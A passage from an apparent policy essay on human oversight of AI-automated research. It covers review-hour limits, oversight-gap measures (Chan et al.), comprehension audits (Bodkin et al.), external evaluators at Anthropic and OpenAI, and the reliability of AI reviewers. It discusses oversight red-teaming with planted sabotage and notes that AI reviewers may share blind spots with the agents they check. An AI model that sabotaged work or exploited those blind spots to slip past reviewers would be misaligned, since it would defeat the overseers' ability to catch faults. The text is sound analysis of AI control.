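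Capping reviewers' hours protects them but doesn't stop the queue from growing. If 130 hours of work arrive each week and reviewers have 100, the backlog grows by 30 hours a week. After a year, a new submission would wait more than 15 weeks. The advantage is that everyone can see the queue and argue about how to ration places in it, whereas careless review is hard to see.

Naito used a simulation to compare this design with hiring and training more reviewers. In the median run, the review load exceeded capacity in year 5 with extra reviewers alone and in year 8 with the limits and scores, although the latter left institutions less money to add capacity. These results depend on assumed growth rates, and most of the advantage disappears if applicants learn to get around the score within about six years. They could well learn sooner, since AI can already rewrite a document to fit a page limit.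 The limit on the number of submissions is more durable, and it is enough on its own if each submission takes no longer to review than before.

The proposal is meant for patent offices, journals and other institutions that accept work from anyone. A laboratory controls its own agents, so it could apply the same principle more simply by starting only as much work as its staff can review. It should set the limit in review hours rather than pull requests, because capping the number of pull requests would encourage longer ones. The main drawback is lost speed. Like the careful firm in the customs example, a company that adopts a limit when its competitors don't may lose business to them.

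### Measuring the oversight gap

To set such a limit, a company needs to know whether its staff are keeping up. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) defines the *oversight gap* as the difference between the oversight AI research needs and the oversight it gets. Automation can widen the gap by producing more work and making people less familiar with the details. It can also narrow the gap, because agents leave detailed records, companies can monitor them continuously, and researchers who no longer write code have more time to check it.

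They propose 14 measures, including how researchers divide their time, how much AI contributes to high-stakes decisions and which actions it may take without human approval. Another is oversight red-teaming, the deliberate sabotage test mentioned earlier, which measures the percentage of sabotage attempts that a company's checks detect. A high percentage would show that the checks can work, though a test in an isolated environment may differ from everyday research.

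Another measure compares the share of AI output that later proves faulty under different levels of oversight. Suppose a laboratory finds faults in 2% of the code that people reviewed and 5% of the code that only AI reviewed. Human review appears to help, but the comparison understates the benefit if the laboratory sent its riskiest changes to people, and there may be no benefit if it sent them the simplest ones. Randomly assigning similar changes to the two kinds of review would give a much clearer answer. Chan and colleagues expect comparing fault rates to take more effort than any other oversight measure they recommend to companies.

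Bodkin and colleagues object that such figures don't show when automation has gone too far. A rise in faults from 2% to 3% might or might not be a reason to stop, whereas a failed audit has a consequence agreed in advance. But auditors also have to decide how much ignorance is too much, so audits only move that judgement to another person. The two approaches work better together, because the measures can point auditors to risky work and the audits can show whether the measures track understanding.

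Mitchell and colleagues warn that monitoring how people oversee agents is a form of workplace surveillance, and that employers could reuse the monitoring data to judge performance. Researchers who expect to be judged this way have a reason to make their review look more thorough than it is.

### Evaluators inside the laboratories

External comprehension audits require outsiders to spend months inside a laboratory. In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI committed to giving independent evaluators access similar to an employee's, and Anthropic called on governments to require such access. Bodkin and colleagues note that neither commitment includes testing what staff understand. Both companies are also certified under ISO 42001, an international standard for managing AI, but its audits check whether management processes exist, not what staff understand.

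Since September, outsiders have published findings from inside Anthropic and OpenAI. METR assessed Anthropic, and METR and Redwood Research conducted a pilot review of OpenAI's systems. The work at Anthropic took 11 weeks, nearly as long as a trial of comprehension audits would take. These reviews suggest that laboratories can give outsiders enough access for such audits if they choose to.

The companies still control much of what outsiders can examine and publish, as they did in the Hugging Face investigation and METR's assessment of Anthropic. METR publicly questioned one of Anthropic's risk judgements, so evaluators who depend on voluntary access can disagree with a company. But a failed comprehension audit would halt releases, which would give a company a much stronger reason to want a lenient auditor.

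An auditor may depend on a laboratory for income or just for continued access, and there are few leading laboratories to work for. Bodkin and colleagues would prefer compulsory audits in which the laboratory can't choose its auditor. Even these would require finding enough people who understand frontier AI research and have no stake in the companies doing it.

### Whether the audits would work

Nobody has yet tried a comprehension audit at a leading laboratory. Bodkin and colleagues propose a pilot of 22 audits, which would have a 90% chance of including at least one failure if 10% of contributions would fail an audit. The pilot would take two auditors about three months (roughly 1,000 hours combined) and about 150 hours of staff time. The laboratory wouldn't have to stop anything because of the results. The auditors would first grade separately, and one criterion for the pilot's success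 would be that they agree at least 90% of the time.

Agreement between two auditors wouldn't show that their grades are right, since both could be lenient in the same way. If the pilot found no gaps, the staff might understand their work, or the auditors might have missed the gaps. The organisers could test the auditors by including a few researchers who pretend to be responsible for another team's work. If the auditors passed them, the questions would be too easy.

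Researchers might also cram for an audit by asking an AI to explain the code the night before, and could then give good answers the next day. The short notice, the follow-up questions and the search for records from the time make this harder but don't rule it out. The laboratory would then at least have one person who understood that contribution. The greater harm would be that auditors wrongly concluded from the sample that staff also understood the hundreds of contributions the audit hadn't examined.

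The audit meetings would take only 102 hours of researchers' time a quarter, assuming 17 audits with four researchers in each. Delays after a failed audit would take more time, as would teams' efforts to understand work before they accept it. At a laboratory where the typical engineer merges eight times as much code as before, a team that had to be ready to explain all of it would probably have to merge less. The audit would then partly limit output, which gives a laboratory in a close race a reason to weaken the grading. Bodkin and colleagues want governments to make the audits compulsory eventually, but a law in one country wouldn't bind competitors elsewhere.

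### If AI checks become reliable

If AI reviewers become very reliable, requiring people to understand every audited contribution could waste scarce expertise and delay useful research. Chan and colleagues compare automated research to high-level programming languages, which let developers build more complex software than they could by writing machine instructions directly. A compiler turns their code into those instructions, which few developers read because they usually have no reason to.

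Bodkin and colleagues answer that AI review can't replace human understanding until there is a strong *safety case*, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe. The comparison with compilers partly supports them. Developers trust compilers because the rules for translating code are precise and many people have used the same compiler for years. An AI reviewer follows no such rules, may change with every new model and can share blind spots with the agent it reviews. *Accountable partial understanding* (2026), a paper on software security, adds that AI can summarise programs too large for people to inspect, but the summaries may omit or distort evidence. It also notes that the same tools produce more software to understand.

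The required level of understanding could change as the evidence improves. If a laboratory had measured how often its AI reviewers missed planted faults, auditors could ask staff to explain what the code must do, what the reviewers check and how often they miss faults, without asking about every part of the implementation. Some people would still need to understand the AI reviewers in depth and practise working without them because, as Lin and colleagues point out, a system that rarely fails gives its overseers few chances to learn. But the laboratories have not published these miss rates, so there is little basis yet for relaxing the requirement.
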